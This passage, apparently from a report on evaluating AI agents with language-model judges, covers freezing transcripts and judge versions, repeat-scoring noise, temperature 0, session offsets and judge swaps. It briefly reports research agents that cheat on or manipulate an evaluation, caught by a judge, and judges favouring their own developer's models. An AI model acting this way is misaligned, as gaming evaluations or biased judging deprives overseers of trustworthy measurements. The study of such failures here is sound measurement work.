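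Plans often need to change after a study starts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* froze its prompts, settings and analysis code separately before each of six stages. It records seventeen amendments, each written before anyone saw the results it affected. Such a record is more convincing if outsiders can check the dates. Rodrigues and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* both acknowledge that outsiders could not check theirs, because the plans were in private repositories. The retailer could publish a hash of its plan on the first day and the plan itself later.

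The plan should cover small decisions too. Im had the judge give each run two verdicts and counted the run as a pass when the verdicts disagreed, which happened in about 2% of runs. Counting these runs as failures, or using a single verdict, changed agreement with the human labels by at most 1.8 percentage points.

The retailer then shuffles its 2,000 calls. If the old judge did all its scoring in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, an afternoon fault at the supplier would look like a difference between the judges. Each call should start a new session containing one transcript. In a shared session, a very bad conversation might raise the score a judge gives the next one, and a judge scoring the same conversation again could copy its earlier answer. It also makes sense to spread the five repeats over several days, in case scores shift from day to day.

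Every call goes into a log that allows additions but no deletions. Sunkavalli (2026) kept one for *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of AI models that mark student essays. The log contains the full text of all 110,571 requests and responses, with request identifiers, response times and the technical information the service returned. A separate list accounts for every call, including one excluded from the analysis because it finished after the supplier had begun to withdraw the model.

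Costs vary widely with what the judge has to do. K-Bench's judges opened files and checked claims against them, which took 151.1 hours of judge time and cost $996.99, or just under two minutes and about 21 cents per assessment. Producing the runs cost $3,649.18, or about $2.28 each. Rodrigues's judges read one short output per call, and 5,757 calls cost $2.71.

### Changes that quietly break the freeze

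A study can keep its stored files intact and still compare scores based on different evidence or from different judges.

This can happen when the judge model changes but its name doesn't. Anthropic gives its older models identifiers with a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and a shorter alias, claude-sonnet-4-5, that points to the latest dated version. A retailer that uses the alias could get one model on Monday and another on Friday. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic's identifiers have no date but still refer to a fixed version, so a name without a date isn't necessarily an alias. The service described in Anthropic's *Get a Model* converts an alias into a full identifier, which the retailer can save with every score. If a supplier has no similar service, re-scoring a few fixed texts at intervals, as Sunkavalli did with a set of essays, can reveal an update.

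Even a fixed identifier doesn't guarantee that a judge model runs under known conditions. Yu and colleagues compared two judge models on the same transcripts but couldn't check whether the provider had added the same hidden instructions to both. Running a downloadable model on one's own computers avoids this problem, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* identified the exact files of each such model by a hash. A fixed version may still judge the same transcript differently from one call to the next, so *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used a fixed version and repeated every judgement ten times.

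A supplier may also withdraw a model. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it marked the English ones. The plan ruled out a substitute, so the study has no English scores from that model. The retailer should therefore run its comparison while both versions are available.

The judge may also receive less text than the retailer saved. Some software shortens long transcripts before sending them, so a new judge with a larger input limit may receive text that the old one did not. Im's judge received at most 600 characters of each tool result, and only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. These limits affected 57 of the 120 runs that people had checked. When the judge read all 120 in full, its agreement with the human labels changed by at most two percentage points, and it still passed 10 of the 11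 forbidden database changes. Shortening did little harm in this case, but Im could establish that only because the full transcripts still existed.

Summaries carry a similar risk. Im also tested a safeguard in which a second model checked each planned database change before the agent made it. This model read a digest that omitted the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, and it rejected valid requests. K-Bench's judges also read a digest, but a program produced it by fixed rules, so the same transcript always gave the same digest. If a language model writes the summary, the retailer should generate it once, save it and give every judge that copy. In all these cases, saving the length and hash of the exact text sent to the judge makes differences detectable.

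A judge with live tools can bring in evidence from outside the transcript, and that evidence can change between scorings. Suppose the old judge looks up the refund policy on the retailer's website in March and finds a limit of thirty days, and the new judge looks it up in May and finds a limit of fourteen. The two judges disagree about the same refund, though each correctly applied the policy it found. Both judges should have a saved copy of the policy from the date of the conversation and no access to the internet or the live order system. If a judge does need tools, the log should contain each tool call and its result.

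Missing scores can do as much damage. Suppose the old judge returns a readable score for 190 of the 200 conversations, with an average of 82. The other ten are long and went badly, and the judge's answers break off before the score. The new judge gives the same scores to the 190 and an average of 40 to the other ten. Its overall average is 79.9, so it looks 2.1 points harsher, but only because it scored the ten conversations that the old judge didn't. The retailer should compare the judges on the conversations that both scored, and report separately how many scores each one failed to return.

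The study's log should contain the raw text of every answer and the reason for each retry. Of K-Bench's 4,806 assessments, 4,798 were usable at the first attempt, six at the second and two at the third, so none were missing. In Rodrigues's study, five answers broke off after giving all the required labels, and 17 requests failed three times. Rodrigues read the labels from the five and repeated the 17, then reported that the main result was the same with and without each change. A study also needs a rule for when to retry, because retrying whenever a score looks odd would gradually remove the judge's unusual scores.

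Judges sometimes return scores that aren't on the scale. Some of Sunkavalli's judges gave marks such as 100 on an essay scale that goes up in steps of 40. A rule fixed in advance moved each of these to the nearest permitted mark, or to the lower one when two were equally near, so 100 became 80. The log kept the original marks. Software errors must be handled separately from bad scores. If a task refers to a rule that Yu and colleagues' grading program doesn't recognise, the program reports an error instead of marking the agent as failed.

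The rubric must also stay the same until scoring is finished, because changing it can affect the scores more than any difference between agents. Yu and colleagues let an agent submit customers' requests itself, which their original rubric penalised, and only 1 of 120 runs passed both the outcome and process checks. When they removed the checks on who submitted the request and scored the same transcripts again, 22 passed. Brueckner and colleagues gave their rubric a version number and a date, and published it in full. If the retailer finds a mistake in its rubric after 900 scores, it has to start again with the corrected version or finish with the flawed one. Recording a hash of the rubric beside each score would show whether different versions had been used.

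Default settings can cause a similar mixture. According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, Inspect combines the models a user names for re-scoring with those recorded in the old log. A user who forgets to name the judge may therefore get the old one, so it helps to save the full configuration that actually ran.

### What a saved transcript cannot hold

A written record of a phone call loses tone of voice, so "That's great, thanks" could come from a delighted customer or a furious one. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers checked the sound quality of interviews, which no judge could assess from text. Keeping the recording helps only if the judge can process sound, and it still leaves out anything that happened after the call.

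Text records also miss parts of the systems around the agent. If a tool reports that a refund succeeded but the bank rejects it two days later, the transcript still shows a success. Im counted a database change as completed when the tool returned no error, which is reasonable in a simulation but less safe with real banks and couriers. The agent may also have relied on a web page that has since changed, or followed instructions that its supplier never disclosed. A hash can't reveal these gaps, because it only shows that the file hasn't changed since someone saved it.

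A transcript also cannot show how the customer would have responded to a better answer. A judge can say the agent should have apologised sooner, but only a new conversation could show whether doing so would have helped.

### A checklist

1. Draw the transcripts at random, record any weights, and keep failed runs.
2. Save messages, tool calls, tool results, files, the final system state and the agent's exact version.
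3. Convert files to their final format, hash them, make them read-only, and keep the hashes elsewhere.
4. Remove agent names, revealing details and earlier scores from everything the judge sees.
5. Fix the judge's full version identifier, prompt, rubric, settings and tools.
6. Write the analysis plan, including rules for ties, retries and missing scores, and give it a date that others can check.
7. Shuffle the calls, start a new session for each, and spread repeats over several days.
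8. For every call, log the exact input and its hash, the raw answer, the configuration, the time and any error or retry.
9. Check the hashes again, account for every planned score, and report each departure from the plan.

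## Experiments that score the same transcript again with the same judge

The retailer's repeat variance of 0.5 was invented. Few studies include the repeated runs and repeated scorings needed to measure actual repeat variance and compare it with run variance.

### Voice agents that took each call five times

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents, which serve people over the phone. In each of 213 scenarios, a simulated caller rings an airline, an IT help desk or the HR department of a healthcare employer. To analyze noise, Bogavelli and colleagues had four agents take every call five times and had the judges score each of the 4,260 calls three times. From these scores, they estimated task, run and repeat variance separately for each agent. The ranges below run from the lowest agent's estimate to the highest.

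| What the judge scored | Scenario | Run | Repeat scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief enough to follow by ear | 7.8–26.4% | 42.0–56.7% | 30.4–37.5% |
| Moves the conversation forward | 4.0–20.9% | 54.4–59.1% | 23.2–36.8% |
| Faithful to policies and facts | 20.9–41.9% | 40.4–65.1% | 14.0–20.6% |
| Speaks names, codes and amounts correctly | 0.0–21.1% | 69.4–80.4% | 9.5–28.4% |
| Hears names and codes correctly (two agents) | 19.7–26.1% | 68.4–72.0% | 5.5–8.2% |

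Runs contributed more than repeat scoring for every agent and every quality. They were also the largest source in every case except the faithfulness of GPT-Realtime-1.5, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% and runs for 40.4%.

These shares are easy to misread because their totals differ. Brevity scores hardly vary, so a little noise makes up a large share of their total and makes the judge look least steady on brevity. Multiplying each share by its total gives the noise itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between repeat scorings is 0.05 to 0.06 for brevity and 0.12 to 0.17 for faithfulness. The judge rates brevity turn by turn, so each call's brevity score combines many ratings, while faithfulness gets one rating for the whole call.

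Bogavelli and colleagues also tested whether an agent's scores vary more between calls than between repeated scorings of the same call. For each scenario, they subtracted the spread over three scorings of the same call from the spread over the agent's five calls. If the two spreads were equally large, the difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the researchers flipped the signs at random 10,000 times. In all 16 combinations of agent and quality, random flips almost never gave an average difference as large as the real one (p < 0.0001). The result is weaker within single fields. For one agent's brevity in airline calls, the average spread was 0.049 between calls and 0.040 between scorings (p = 0.004). Another agent's speech scores in airline calls never varied, so the difference could not be tested.

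Some of the run variance comes from the caller, which is also a language model and can word a request differently each time. The software repeats any call in which the caller strays from its instructions, which happened in 12% of trials in one check. But a caller that follows its instructions can still make a call easier or harder.

Based on the table, the number of scorings worth buying per run depends on the quality being scored. If a run costs ten times as much as a scoring, the earlier rule for a fixed set of tasks gives about three scorings per run for the agent with the noisiest brevity scores, and one for hearing names and codes.

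### Research agents and a second reading of their logs

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of judge to assess how AI agents handle evidence during long research tasks, such as ten hours spent improving a small language model. The judge picks out quotations from the agent's log and answers narrow questions about them, such as whether two statements mean the same thing. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used. Ordinary software, not the judge, then calculates the scores from counts. One score, for example, depends on the share of experiments whose results the agent read and drew a conclusion from.

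Shi and colleagues had the same judge score up to 40 logs a second time. They compared the change in score with the difference in score between two runs of the same agent on the same task. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and the table shows average absolute differences, with the number of pairs in brackets.

| Dimension | Same log, scored twice | Same agent, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs rest on evidence | 0.04 (37) | 0.12 (33) |
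| Experiments give usable answers | 0.05 (40) | 0.14 (35) |
| Repairs or explains failed ideas | 0.16 (12) | 0.23 (10) |
| Doesn't manipulate the evaluation | 0.09 (40) | 0.14 (35) |
| Share of output spent on actions | 0.00 (35) | 0.02 (31) |
| Works on several subjects at once | 0.09 (39) | 0.16 (35) |
| Tests new ideas or refines old ones | 0.13 (35) | 0.11 (31) |
| Changes subject after a bad result | 0.11 (21) | 0.13 (15) |
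| Builds new ideas on proven ones | 0.13 (4) | 0.10 (2) |
| States a hypothesis before testing it | 0.10 (28) | 0.16 (27) |

The right-hand column also includes scoring noise, because the judge had to score both runs. This matters little for the first two rows. For an agent's habit of changing subject after a bad result, the two columns show 0.11 and 0.13, which leaves almost no room for a difference between the runs. For testing new ideas or refining old ones, scoring the same log again changed the score more than a second run did, so a gap between two runs on that trait may mean nothing. Scoring again also changed the score more for building on proven ideas, but with only four pairs in one column and two in the other, that could easily be chance.

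Much of the difference between rows comes from how the scores are calculated from counts. A second reading typically changed a count by one. The software gives a rate only if the log has at least five opportunities. One changed verdict moves the rate by 0.20 when there are five opportunities, but by less than 0.02 when there are 64. The score for repairing failed research ideas varies so much between readings partly because few ideas fail outright in any one log. The score for manipulation is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of instances the judge finds, so the first instance lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

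Shi and colleagues report a median change of 0.04 over all these scores, using a procedure that needs a median of 652 judge calls per log and takes a majority vote at every question. Scores from a judge that reads each log once and gives it a number could vary much more.

### Many repeats on short texts

Repeating a judgement is much cheaper when the text is a chatbot's answer or a summary, and four studies have done this on a larger scale. None of them used agent transcripts, which have tool calls and dozens of steps, so their figures are evidence about judges but only indirect evidence about judging agents.

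Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and also scored each answer on its own 50 times, from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The median rate across questions was only 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, but each judge had rates above 20% on eight questions, which raised the average. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

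Not all of this is repeat noise. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between comparisons, so the prompt varied, and a judge sensitive to order would change its verdict for that reason.

Yagubyan reports that differences between answers, rather than differences between repeats, accounted for 58% of the variance in the 1-to-10 scores for GPT-4o-mini and 77% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan deliberately chose good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so both percentages would probably be higher for more varied answers. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

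Yagubyan then asked how many comparisons it takes for a majority vote to match the verdict of all 50. On average, one comparison matched it 86.6% of the time, three were enough for 90%, and eleven were enough for 95%. Three comparisons were enough for 95% on the 14 questions where fewer than a tenth of the comparisons went against the majority, but 50 weren't enough to reach 95% on the other 15.

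Simple probability accounts for most of that difference. If a judge prefers an answer in 90% of comparisons, the majority of three comparisons favours that answer 97% of the time. If it prefers the answer in 54% of comparisons, a majority of eleven favours it only 61% of the time. Judging every pair of answers eleven times would therefore waste calls on the easy cases and leave the close ones unsettled. Starting with three comparisons and adding more where they disagree makes more sense. If the judge still splits almost evenly after twenty, it is better to record "no clear preference" than a winner. Yagubyan's standard is the judge's own verdict, so these percentages don't show whether the majority is right.

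In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models as judges, three times each, on several kinds of task. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Researchers often ask for at least 0.8. On judging whether a summary contradicted its source article, Llama 3.1 reached 0.33, a DeepSeek-R1 model 0.63 and Qwen 3 0.79. On choosing the better of two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, the figures fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

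Repeatability also depended on the criterion. When the DeepSeek and Qwen judges scored the same summaries again from 1 to 5, their scores agreed well on coherence and factual consistency but poorly on fluency. The low alpha for fluency could come from small changes in score. If nearly all the summaries read smoothly, most scores will be 4 or 5, and with so little variation between summaries, a few changes between 4 and 5 can lower alpha sharply.

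Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five commercial models score the answers a company's internal chatbot gave to real questions. The models scored each answer ten times for relevance, accuracy and completeness, from 0 to 1. Completeness varied most. Lau's prompt may explain this, because it supplies only the question and the answer, without the company documents that would show what is missing, and doesn't describe an answer worth 0.5. The judge therefore has to decide each time what a complete answer would contain and how much to deduct.

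Some of the worst cases did not show in the averages. At the higher of two temperature settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most answers the same accuracy score in every run, but on a few questions it alternated between 0 and 1. A company that lets through only answers scoring above 0.5 would be leaving those cases to chance. Some of the variation may also have come from Lau's software. The judges sometimes departed from the required format, and the program that extracted the scores misread those responses.

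*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest of the four studies and has the most reassuring figures. It covers about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, all at temperature 0. For 16 of the judges, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times with caching off. Average test–retest reliability (a judge's agreement with itself) was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set that includes mathematics and programming, where one answer is objectively correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.988 to 0.915, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at about 0.98.

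Norman and colleagues also swapped the two answers to see whether the judge would still choose the same one. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge, with a reliability of 0.992, favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also highly repeatable but had a milder position preference. Judges with this preference are so repeatable partly because their verdicts depend on the order of the answers, which doesn't change between repeats.

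Lau argues that a judge which is always wrong in the same way does less harm than an erratic one, because users can learn to ignore it. That is true for users who know about the error, but anyone who compared the sixteen judges only by repeated scoring would have picked the Qwen judge as the best.

### Slide decks whose scores moved together

All the calculations so far assume that each repeat is a separate draw. Gibert, Despujols and Rochet (2026), in *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, found signs that this assumption can fail badly. They were developing a system that uses a language model, financial calculations and templates to write slide decks for corporate bankers. They scored finished documents, not transcripts, but they had the same problem as the retailer. After each round of engineering changes, they needed to know whether a higher score meant a better deck.

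Claude Opus scored 17 decks against a 100-point rubric, with 20 points for figures that agree across slides and can be traced to a source. It also judged whether each deck was fit to send. The judge saw several decks in each session, grouped by type. In rounds 7 and 8, Gibert and colleagues ran the whole evaluation twice in parallel on byte-identical files. The table shows how far the second pass differed from the first.

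| Session | Decks | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company coverage | 3 | +0.7 | +4.7 |
| Credit reviews | 5 | +5.6 | +0.2 |
| Financing | 5 | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 4 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| All decks | 17 | +2.0 | +1.1 |

A different session produced most of the overall shift in each round, and the decks in those sessions seem to have gone up together. Differences for single decks had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the decks had varied independently, the average of five credit reviews would typically have moved by about 1.8 points, but it moved by 5.6. The average of three coverage decks would typically have moved by about 2.3 points, but it moved by 4.7.

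Gibert and colleagues don't establish why. One plausible reason is that a language model reads everything in its session before it writes the next word, including the earlier decks and the marks it gave them. A generous mark for the first deck can then become the standard for the second. A weak deck might also make the decks near it look good, but that would happen in both passes and so wouldn't affect the difference between them.

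Whatever the cause, scores that share an offset are not independent, and treating them as independent makes their average look too precise. Suppose each session has its own random offset and each deck adds independent noise, both with a variance of 4. An analyst who treats the 17 scores as independent will put the variance of their average at 8/17, or 0.47. But all the decks in a session share its offset, so the offsets contribute 4 × (3² + 5² + 5² + 4²)/17² = 1.04, and the deck noise adds 4/17 = 0.24. The total is 1.27, so the true standard error is 1.13 points, while the analyst reports 0.69. Putting more decks into each of the four sessions would barely help, because there would still be only four offsets to average. If every deck had its own session, there would be 17 offsets and the analyst's figure would be correct, which is a further reason to start a new session for each transcript.

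If errors were independent across decks, the noise range for the average of all 17 decks in Gibert and colleagues' study would be 1.9 points. The two shifts they observed suggest a range of 3.2 points, a figure they rightly call exploratory, since it rests on only two numbers. Small numbers also limit the statistical tests. A test that treats decks as independent gives p = 0.033 for the shift in round 7, but one that treats the four sessions as the units gives p = 0.375. Four sessions allow only 16 combinations of signs, so the second test couldn't have given a p-value below 0.125 even if every session had moved the same way. The study shows that a shared offset is a serious possibility, but it doesn't establish how large such offsets usually are.

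The average score rose by 6.7, 2.8 and 3.9 points over the first three rounds of changes. The later rounds changed it by −1.8, +0.8 and −0.1 points, which is small enough to come from the judge. If the team had scored each version once and kept whatever raised the average, it could have spent those later rounds choosing versions whose sessions happened to score well.

Single decks need far larger differences to stand out from noise. Two Opus scores for the same deck had to differ by about 8 points. Four other judge models scored the decks once in the original groups and once in randomly mixed ones, and their scores had to differ by 13.5 to 16.1 points. Scoring each deck alongside different decks may explain part of the increase, but the judge models were also different, so the study doesn't show how much each change contributed.

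More surprisingly, Claude Sonnet gave the round-5 decks an average score of 86.8 during development and 73.8 five days later, though the files had not changed and the judge was supposed to be the same. The number of decks it passed as ready to send fell from five to none. Gibert and colleagues could not find the cause, since the settings, the tools and the version behind the name may all have changed. Repeating the scoring on the first day, however many times, would not have revealed the 13-point gap.

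### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle it

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, calculating the probability of every possible next token at each step. At ordinary temperatures it picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, but at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

Setting the temperature to 0 helps some models more than others. In Yagubyan's comparisons, it reduced the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In Lau's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores almost stopped varying, while the variation in the two Claude models' scores hardly changed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became less consistent on completeness.

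Yagubyan suspects that the cause is how the services process requests, but has not tested this. Computer arithmetic makes it a good candidate. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. A language model does an enormous number of such sums for every token. A commercial service also handles many customers' requests together, and the software may split up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the service is.

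A tiny change usually has no effect, because the likeliest token is much more probable than the others. But if a judge gives 7 and 8 almost equal probability, a tiny change can switch which one is likelier. The same can happen in the reasoning a judge writes before its score. Once one word differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two versions can end in different verdicts. This is more likely when judges write long explanations.

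Some of the variation at temperature 0 may come from the order of the answers. Yagubyan's main comparisons shuffled that order, and if the comparisons at temperature 0 did too, the judge did not get the same prompt each time. On one question, half of GPT-4.1-mini's ten verdicts differed from the most common one, which changes in order alone could produce.

Nor is it clear that a judge should run at temperature 0 even where the setting works perfectly. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran their models on their own machines and compared three options for detecting faulty summaries, using people's labels as the standard:

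| Judge | One run, with sampling | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that switching sampling off hurts accuracy. The evidence is thin, because each drop is no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary single runs. The gain from voting, 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run, is more convincing. A judge without sampling can't gain from voting, because its three answers would be identical.

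### Why the studies disagree

Norman and colleagues found that judges nearly always repeat their verdicts on MT-Bench conversations, while Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges often don't. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0, and Haldar and Hockenmaier sampled. The two teams also used different models and different selections of conversations. Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures are lower partly because alpha subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but that can't be the whole explanation, because only 61.3% of verdicts were identical over three runs, which is low even without that correction.

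The choice of judge clearly affects how much repeat scores vary, but it is hard to state a rule. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, Qwen 3 was steadier than Llama 3.1 on most tasks but less steady on fluency. Yagubyan's two judges went against their own majorities equally often, but the newer one's scores were much more reliable. A firm therefore has to measure repeat variance for its own judge on its own kind of transcript.

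Judges seem to score more consistently when the questions are narrow. Shi and colleagues' judge answers closed questions about exact quotations, and its two main evidence scores changed by only 0.04 and 0.05 on a second reading. Lau's judges varied most on the vaguest criterion. But Shi and colleagues also took three votes on each question and combined many answers into each score, so the wording of the questions may explain only part of their judge's consistency.

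The stability of a pass-or-fail verdict depends on how close the case is to the threshold. In Gibert and colleagues' repeats, 7 of 34 verdicts changed, all on decks that scored between 66 and 80, close to Opus's boundary between pass and fail. Shi and colleagues' judge also looked for cheating by research agents, and flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which one benchmark's auditors had found it. All 11 verdicts stayed the same on a second reading, although the underlying scores changed. The flagged runs contained a median of three instances of cheating, and one was enough to flag a run, so the judge could miss one or two without changing the verdict. An agent's pass rate can be unstable simply because many of its transcripts score near the pass mark.

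Finally, the studies report noise at different levels of detail. For one of Bogavelli and colleagues' agents, repeat faithfulness scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, which is too large to rank two calls with confidence. Over that agent's 1,065 calls, independent noise of this size would move the average by about 0.005. The same judge can therefore be adequate for a monthly average but too noisy to decide which customer gets a call back. The 0.005 figure assumes that errors are independent across calls. In Gibert and colleagues' data, averaging 17 decks reduced the noise range from about 8 points to 3.2, whereas independent errors would have reduced it to 1.9.

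## Experiments that change the judge or the rubric and keep the transcripts

Suppose the retailer's old and new judges each score the same 200 frozen conversations once and disagree about whether 40 of them pass. If the old judge would have changed 35 of its own verdicts on a second run, most of that disagreement could be repeat noise rather than a difference in standards. To find out, the retailer has to keep the transcripts fixed, change one part of the judge configuration, and compare the result with a rerun of the original configuration.

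### Subtracting the rerun

Yorke uses 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult coding and mathematics questions on which a judge compares two models' answers. The answers, by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, stay the same. The judge, a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, reads each pair in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts decides whether GPT-4.1 mini wins, loses or ties.

Yorke made three changes to the judge's instructions. The first put accuracy ahead of the test's usual criteria, the second asked for a verdict without reasoning, and the third described the task as coding assistance. Turning each change on or off gives eight setups. Yorke ran the default setup three times and the others twice, all on one day.

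The default runs gave GPT-4.1 mini 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points out of 100. These totals are close because the changes between runs mostly cancelled out, but on average the outcome differed between any two runs on 21.2% of the prompts. From the first run to the second, the outcome shifted in GPT-4.1 mini's favour on 56 prompts and against it on 49.

For each new setup, Yorke takes the share of outcomes that differ from the default setup and subtracts the average of the two setups' rerun rates, meaning the share of outcomes that change when the same setup is run again. When the judge gives only a verdict, 41.6% of outcomes differ from the default. The rerun rates are 21.2% for the default setup and 5.6% for the verdict-only setup, which average 13.4%, so the excess is 28.2 percentage points.

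| Change to the instructions | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from default | New setup's own rerun rate | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| All three | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

Nearly a quarter of the outcomes change under the coding description, but the reruns show that most of these changes are noise. The rest come mainly from the mathematics prompts, for which the description is wrong. Putting accuracy first has a clearer effect on individual outcomes but barely changes the total, because the outcomes shift in both directions.

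The main effect of the verdict-only setup is to turn some wins and losses into ties, which rise from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5%. Only 4.0% of prompts get a different winner. The setup also removes the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the effect may not come from the missing reasoning.

A large shift in the judge's outcome probabilities can produce a small excess. If each setup gives every possible outcome of a prompt a fixed probability, and the runs are independent, the expected excess for that prompt is half the sum of the squared differences between the two setups' probabilities. For example, if the default setup produces a win 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, and the new setup reverses those figures, the expected excess is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2, or 4 percentage points.

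An excess can also appear when the usual verdict stays the same. If the default setup gives a win 70% of the time and a tie otherwise, while the new one always gives a win, the excess is 9 points. Some of the verdict-only setup's 28.2-point excess may arise this way, since its verdicts are much more consistent across repeated runs than the default's. Yorke counts that added consistency as part of the instructions' effect.

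These rates would probably be lower for most pairs of models. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, so many prompts were close calls. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when a separate default run had ended in a tie, and about 5% of the time when that run had shown one of the two strongest levels of preference.

### Higher scores or a different order

A new judge can raise every agent's score by the same amount without changing their ranking, but the ranking changes if a lower-ranked agent gains on a higher-ranked one by more than the gap between their scores.

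*MLIRBench* (Maganti, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on 900 frozen responses, 100 from each of nine models. For each response, a model had read two versions of a small program, in a format compilers use between source code and machine code, and predicted whether they would behave the same. Software runs both versions to check this prediction, which counts for a third of the score. A judge awards the rest for the model's predicted outputs and its explanation.

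When GPT-5.4 Mini judged all the responses three more times, each model's average stayed within 1.15 points of its original score out of 100. GPT-4.1 then judged the same responses and scored every model higher than GPT-5.4 Mini had in the first repeat. Eight of the nine models gained between 4.7 and 6.7 points, so most of the change was a roughly uniform increase. Llama 4 gained only 1.21 points, but this didn't affect its rank because it was already last. The only models to change places were GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which had been less than half a point apart.

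The judges differed more than these totals show, because software set a third of the score and that third could not change. The total rose by about 5.2 points on average, which equals about 7.8 points out of 100 on the part the judges scored. GPT-4.1 may also be the less careful judge, because in 111 of its 738 judgements on programs that ran successfully, the component scores were inconsistent with one another.

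Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison with agent transcripts, using GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to judge the same 720 runs by six customer-service agents. The number of runs that passed both the outcome and process checks rose from 100 to 106, and no agent overtook another, although one tie broke. But the judges disagreed on the process check for 56 runs. GLM-5.1 rose from 26 passes to 34, while Qwen3.5 Plus fell from 10 to 7. These changes didn't reorder the agents because GLM-5.1 was already first and Qwen3.5 Plus was near the bottom.

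The judges agreed on 92% of the process verdicts, but two judges who each passed about 15% of runs at random would agree about three quarters of the time. Some agreement was also automatic, because a run that broke one of the software's fixed rules failed whatever the judge thought. Yu and colleagues don't report how often either judge would have changed its own verdicts on a second reading, so they can't tell how many of the 56 disagreements came from random variation in each judge's verdicts.

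In Yorke's data, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed GPT-4.1 mini's total by 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. That share was 19.0 percentage points higher than when GPT-4.1 judged everything again three months later. Yorke also measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.435 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini but only 0.763 between GPT-4.1 and itself, so 0.763 is a fairer standard for Gemini than 1.

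Rankings were less consistent in a study that compared judges with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one visitor's vote. Five judges compared the same answers, seeing each pair in both orders. Han and Kim ranked the nine models that wrote the answers, once from the votes and once from each judge's verdicts. Two random rankings of nine models would put 18 of the 36 pairs of models in opposite orders on average.

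| Judge | Same verdict in three scorings | Kappa with human votes | Pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.20 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.22 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.05 | 15 |

Before collecting the main results, Han and Kim decided to call the rankings stable if the median Kendall's τ was above 0.8. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. To meet the threshold, the median judge could reverse at most three pairs, but it reversed six, for a τ of 0.67. Individual judges' values ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict all three times on 81% of the comparisons, yet its ranking was not much closer to the voters' than a random one.

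One reason is that the judges were harsher on some companies' models than on others'. Opus and Sonnet, for example, favoured models from their own developer, Anthropic, more than voters did, ranking Claude Opus 4 fourth when voters ranked it seventh. But a judge that disagrees with the votes isn't necessarily wrong, because votes record what visitors preferred. Luna also ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have affected its verdicts. And Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though for a practical reason.

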